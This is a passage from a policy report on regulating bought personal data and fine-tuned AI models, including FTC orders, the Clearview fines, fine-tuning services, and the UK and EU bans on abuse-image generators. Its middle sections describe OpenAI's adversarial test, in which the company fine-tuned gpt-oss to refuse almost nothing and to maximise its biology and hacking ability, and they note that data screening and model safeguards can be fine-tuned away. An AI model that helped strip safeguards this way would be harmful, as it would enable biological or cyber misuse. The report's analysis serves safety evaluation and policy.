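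The orders list types of sensitive place, such as clinics, churches, schools and military sites, and require the companies to remove visits to them from the data they sell. This hides those visits but may leave the rest of a person's location trail, which still begins and ends at their home, so a buyer could still identify them. None of these 2024 settlements included a fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first unfair practice.

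An exception in Gravy's order matters even more for surveillance. It still lets the company and its subsidiary Venntel, which supplied location data to federal agencies, sell or use sensitive location data in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement.

### What agencies can buy without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company, which means showing a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. An agency can buy similar records from a broker without a warrant. McKenna (2023) wrote in *Why US agencies buy personal info* that federal law restricts how the government gathers personal information but largely does not address purchases. The bulk data rule does not fill this gap, because it exempts the official business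 of the US government.

The agencies argue that *Carpenter* concerned records the government forces a company to hand over, not products on open sale. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data. It added that it had allowed staff to search the American part of its location data five times in two and a half years. Agencies also value bought data early in an investigation, when they may be looking for an unknown person and can't yet show probable cause against anyone.

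The Biden White House opposed a bill to ban such purchases in 2024. It argued that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same records, so the bill would weaken national security without giving Americans any privacy. This is a fair criticism of a ban that covers only the government. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest or deport the people it finds, which is why the Constitution limits its searches. The argument also supports restricting the sales themselves, which would apply to every buyer.

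Internal rules have not always worked. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following the department's own privacy policies. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, published a common framework for buying and handling sensitive commercial data.

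The bill that the White House opposed, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have required a court order for many of these purchases. It passed the House 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The gap apparently remained open in late 2026. Patel was still writing about a "commercial data loophole" in July. In September, *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) called for wider coverage and independent oversight under the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on federal agencies' records about individuals. In 2025, Montana became the first state to close the gap for its own state and local agencies, but a state law can't stop federal agencies from buying data.

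Sherman, who led the Duke study, asks for a more modest change. In Sherman (2026), *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, he argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it. He says the transparency gap between them and the intelligence agencies widened when ODNI published its first report on commercial data in September 2026. That report gave figures on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, some of its uses and some of the spending. Disclosure would not stop any purchase, but it could help settle whether agencies already run language models over bought records, which was still conjecture in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

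States can also act against the sellers. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive personal data, including precise locations, with no general exception for consent. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that in August 2026 advocates asked the state to investigate brokers that they say break its privacy law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies. The allegations are unproven. If the state agreed with them, the brokers would have to stop selling the data whoever the buyer was, so a state consumer law could limit federal surveillance without action by Congress.

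### Europe's rules and Clearview

The European Union starts from the opposite presumption. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, a company needs a legal basis to process anyone's personal data, even if the data are public, and a stronger one for biometric data that identify people. Individuals can demand to see their data and have them deleted, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

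Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban has no compute threshold, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. It targets the building of the database rather than the model that compares faces. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not stop a developer from scraping faces to train a model that draws imaginary people, because such a model does not recognise anyone. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

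Clearview AI, whose scraped collection of faces police use to name strangers, is the best test of whether such rules work against a company abroad. Five European regulators have fined it under the GDPR or its British equivalent:

| Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Britain, 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023; a higher one revived the case in October 2025 |
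| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The fines issued in euros total €95.7 million. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of their residents' faces and delete those it had. The company replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and was not subject to its law. By Clearview's own count, its collection has more than tripled since 2022, so the fines did not stop the scraping, but they may have helped keep European police forces from becoming customers. Sweden's regulator had already fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview's app.

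In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If convicted, the managers could be arrested when travelling to Europe.

American law has had more effect on Clearview because the company's money and customers are in the United States. Illinois lets individuals sue over biometric data used without their consent. To settle a suit under that law, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a class-action settlement that gives members of the class a 23 per cent stake in the company's value. Neither settlement required Clearview to shut down its database or stop serving the federal government.

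### Orders to delete a model

Deleting a training dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy the model as well. The first order aimed at face recognition was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company extracted millions of images of faces from its users' photos, combined them with public datasets and trained a recognition system that it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, though it had promised to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos, the face templates it had made without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

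The second case, in 2022, involved the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its app Kurbo for children as young as eight. The government accused the company of collecting children's data, including weight and food intake, without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

These deletion orders work regardless of a model's size and deny a company the benefit of data it should not have had, but they are less effective at removing a capability. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without its users' photographs. Other pictures of faces were available, and a strong face recognition model is cheap to train. A deletion order is more damaging when the company can't replace the data, as with a population's medical histories. Compliance is also hard to check,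 since someone could keep a copy of an adapter or a small model on a memory stick.

### Data already sold

Most of these rules do little about data that has already been sold or collected. The bulk data rule covers only deals made since 8 April 2025, so a Chinese company that bought a million location trails in 2024 can keep them. Europe's scraping ban forbids creating or expanding a face database, so a database completed before the ban and not expanded since would have to be challenged under the GDPR. California's deletion request applies to brokers and their contractors. An insurer or police force that has already bought a copy need not delete it, but a buyer that is itself a registered broker will receive the same request.

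In the Gravy Analytics case, the FTC tried to reach customers who had already bought data. It required the company to tell those who had received location data in the previous three years that they should delete it, anonymise it or remove sensitive places from it. The customers were not parties to the settlement, so the notice was closer to a request than an order. A month after the settlement was announced, a hacker posted a sample of tens of millions of location points that appeared to be Gravy's, and the company's Norwegian parent reported a breach.

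Stopping new sales still helps over time, because some personal data go out of date. People move house, change jobs and replace their phones, so a broker's file from 2024 is a poor guide to where someone will be tonight. An immigration agency or a stalker needs fresh records, and without them an old collection becomes less useful every month. Photos of faces stay useful for much longer, as Grother's test with his own old portrait showed. A genome never changes, which is a good reason for the bulk data rule to set its lowest threshold, 100 people, for genomic data.

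## What can controls on fine-tuning and on fine-tuned models achieve?

A company that bought location trails or medical records before the rules changed can still train a model on them. It will probably fine-tune an existing model because that costs little, which gives regulators another chance to act. Their options depend on who holds the model's weights (its trained parameters). Some AI companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload examples and can use the adapted model but don't get a copy, so the AI company can check the customer, the data and the result. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model in private, so controls then have to target the data, the finished model or the websites that distribute it.

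### Fine-tuning as a service

A customer doesn't need much data to change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, such as threats, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. No category deals specifically with biology or hacking, though the one for advice on committing crimes could cover some of both.

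OpenAI is closing this service. According to its timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped new training by organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working eight days later, when OpenAI retires their base models.

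The closure shows that while a company holds a model's weights, it can switch off every adapted version on a chosen date, whatever data the customers used. OpenAI doesn't give safety as a reason for the closure.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, has checked both the training data and the fine-tuned model. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as it stood in November 2025, describes an automatic scan of the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training starts. If the scan finds too much harmful content, the training job fails. After training, Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the model and blocks it if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't relax these limits. Microsoft keeps only the verdict from these checks and not the training data, which protects customers' secrets but leaves less evidence for anyone who later investigates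 a misused model.

Google still offers fine-tuning. In July 2026 Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example and recommended at least 100 to 500 training examples. Evaluation after training is optional, and the sample evaluation measures fluency. Google also monitors how customers use its models in general. It uses automated classifiers to look for signs of abuse and may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*.

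In June 2026, Amazon Web Services' *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as available for fine-tuning. Haiku was Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model when *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (Anthropic, 2024) announced the option, so an attacker would gain little by choosing it over a recent open-weight model.

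Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's instructions describe an identity check specific to fine-tuning. A customer needs an account and a way to pay, which leaves a record, but a front company can supply both. A know-your-customer check like the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for data vendors would be stricter. OpenAI's refusal of new customers is a crude substitute, since it limits fine-tuning to organisations with a history on the platform.

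*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) explains that screening submitted data does not catch every dangerous dataset, because a dataset can look innocuous and still produce a dangerous model. Testing the finished model is also unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of two models and found that safety scores can vary between training runs that differ only in trivial ways, so passing a safety test once is weak evidence that a model is safe. A company that runs the service can keep monitoring the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is probably more useful than either check.

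### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so it has to work out beforehand what other people might turn the model into. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

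The researchers first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. For biology, they gave it web search and trained it on public question sets, the company's own data and exercises that another model had helped write. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

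The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights the company had kept private, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had written training data for that task.

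Training on hacking achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

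According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, and it released the model.

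The study is weaker evidence about specialised data than it first appears. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web search and to the model no longer refusing. In hacking, the model had never refused the test questions and rarely found anything useful online, so any improvement had to come from the 264 challenges, and there was almost none. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon. This fits the view that hacking depends heavily on general ability, though the dataset was small.

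An outsider with better data might have gone further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and left out important skills. For instance, the sets contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also note that an attacker could add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

They offer some evidence that this would not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved several collections of biological text in gpt-oss's training data, but not in the data for o4-mini, another of its models. Once neither model refused, the two did about equally well on biology tests. But halving a large supply of text is mild compared with removing a subject altogether, which left a large deficit in the protein experiments. The comparison also could not represent a laboratory with unpublished measurements of viruses, because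 OpenAI's training sets contained no such data.

The choice of comparison models also matters. The researchers did not fine-tune the three Chinese models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Over time, though, comparing each model with its rivals may be too permissive. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, each step looks small, but the best available score rises by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging a model's absolute abilities as well. A year later, Moonshot used a similar relative standard when it weakened Kimi's hacking ability just enough to avoid extending the frontier.

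Any such test also covers only the training methods and data that the testers have. The published weights of gpt-oss will still be available when attackers have better methods and data than OpenAI had in 2025. Few developers could repeat the test, which relied on one of the best-equipped training teams in the industry. Such testing makes sense for a handful of large models, but not for tens of thousands of adapters.

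### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and meet other duties. Someone who modifies another company's model could in principle become a provider too, but the European Commission's guidelines limit this to modifications that use more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to its *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields adds that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute should use a threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

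An adapter that imitates one person's face comes nowhere near this limit. For the early version of Stable Diffusion, one-third of the training compute is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, while 15 minutes of adapter training on a home graphics card takes about 9 × 10^16:

(5.7 × 10^22) / (9 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000

Training the adapter takes about 1/630,000 of the compute that would make its creator a provider. The same card would have to run continuously for 18 years to reach that threshold.

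The Commission intended most fine-tuning to fall below the limit, so that a bakery adapting a chatbot to its menu wouldn't take on the duties of an AI company. Even above the limit, it asks modifiers only to document what they changed. Compute is a sensible basis for allocating paperwork, but the guidelines also use it to judge whether a modification has significantly changed a model's abilities or risk, which it measures poorly. Restoring the missing ability in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models took at most 0.4 per cent of the original compute, less than an eightieth of the limit.

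A lower fraction would not solve the problem. The Commission would have to set it below one two-millionth to cover the face adapter, and the rule would then cover nearly everyone who has ever fine-tuned an image model. Lawmakers who want to stop a particular use of small models have therefore started to ban the finished tool.

### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

Britain already bans making, possessing or distributing AI-made sexual abuse images of children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include an adapter file of a few megabytes. The offence applies regardless of the model's size or training compute, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

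The offence could help police who seize a computer with a model on it but no pictures. It could also cover someone who only makes adapters for others. A director or manager who agrees to a company's offence, or knowingly lets it happen, is also personally liable.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this section did not take effect that day. In late July, the government's legislation website still marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom.

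Several defences limit its reach. A person who received a generator without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who had no reason to suspect what the file was. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company that unknowingly stores a user's generator commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it knows. This gives hosting sites a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to search for such models themselves.

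Another defence covers safety testing, because a test that produced an abuse image would otherwise be a crime. DIGIT reported that the government decided to let authorised testers, such as child-safety charities and technology companies, examine models before release. The Act lets a minister authorise organisations to possess generators for such purposes. Without this defence, developers could not lawfully check whether removing sexual material from the training data had worked.

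The wording concerns what a tool is for, so a general image model shouldn't become illegal merely because somebody could misuse it. Some models on the dark-web forum that the IWF studied are harder cases because they had extra training on adult sexual content. A prosecutor would presumably have to show that somebody had adapted such a model, at least partly, to make images of children. The same Act creates a parallel offence for generators of fake intimate images, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

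This approach suits tools with no legitimate use outside testing and investigation. It would work badly for most other small models that worry people. A model that ranks viral mutations can help design a vaccine, and a hospital may use face recognition to find a missing patient. If Parliament banned possession of such models, the ban would mostly affect people with good reasons to have them.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

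The EU has added a similar ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

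Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) sets out the version of the ban that negotiators agreed in May. The ban forbids companies to put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images, or to market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from making them. The second prohibition is much broader, because it can apply to a general image generator whose maker never intended that use. Like the British offence, the ban has no compute threshold.

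Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable, which is hardest for downloadable models because users can fine-tune away many of the safeguards. Few open-weight image models could meet a standard that requires safeguards to survive fine-tuning, but a standard that only requires developers to include safeguards at release would have little effect on people who run modified copies at home.

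Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the EU ban "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament press release *AI Act*. It should work best against apps that advertise, charge money and appear in app stores, because they have to be visible to customers and regulators can find them too. Copies that circulate without a company behind them are harder to stop. The original DeepNude app of 2019 was a variant of a lightweight image model, and Puri notes that cloned versions still exist. The ban had been in effect for only three days by 5 December 2026, so there was no useful evidence of its results.

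### Civitai's removal of models of real people

Hosting sites can act faster than courts. In May 2025 Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues had counted celebrity models, banned all models made to depict real people. The company cited pressure from payment processors as well as new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

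404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users responded by organising an archive, uploading more than 5,000 models from Civitai to Hugging Face. That is about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although the counts were made on different dates and may cover different models. People had already downloaded the models so often that other copies were surely on users' own computers.

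The ban may still have reduced harm. Civitai had search, tags and download counts, which made it easy for a casual visitor to find a model of a particular actress. A user who can't find one has to collect pictures of her and train an adapter, and some people won't bother, though nobody appears to have measured how many. The ban probably matters less for private individuals, because someone who wanted fake pictures of a colleague was unlikely to find a ready-made model of her anyway.

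Another site, Tensor.Art, soon announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. It too blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Card companies and their partners can force a site to change its rules within weeks, without proving that any model is illegal. They are also unaccountable to the people affected and may cut off lawful adult material along with the abuse. They can't put the same pressure on a group that swaps adapters for free over an encrypted network, because it has no payment account to lose.
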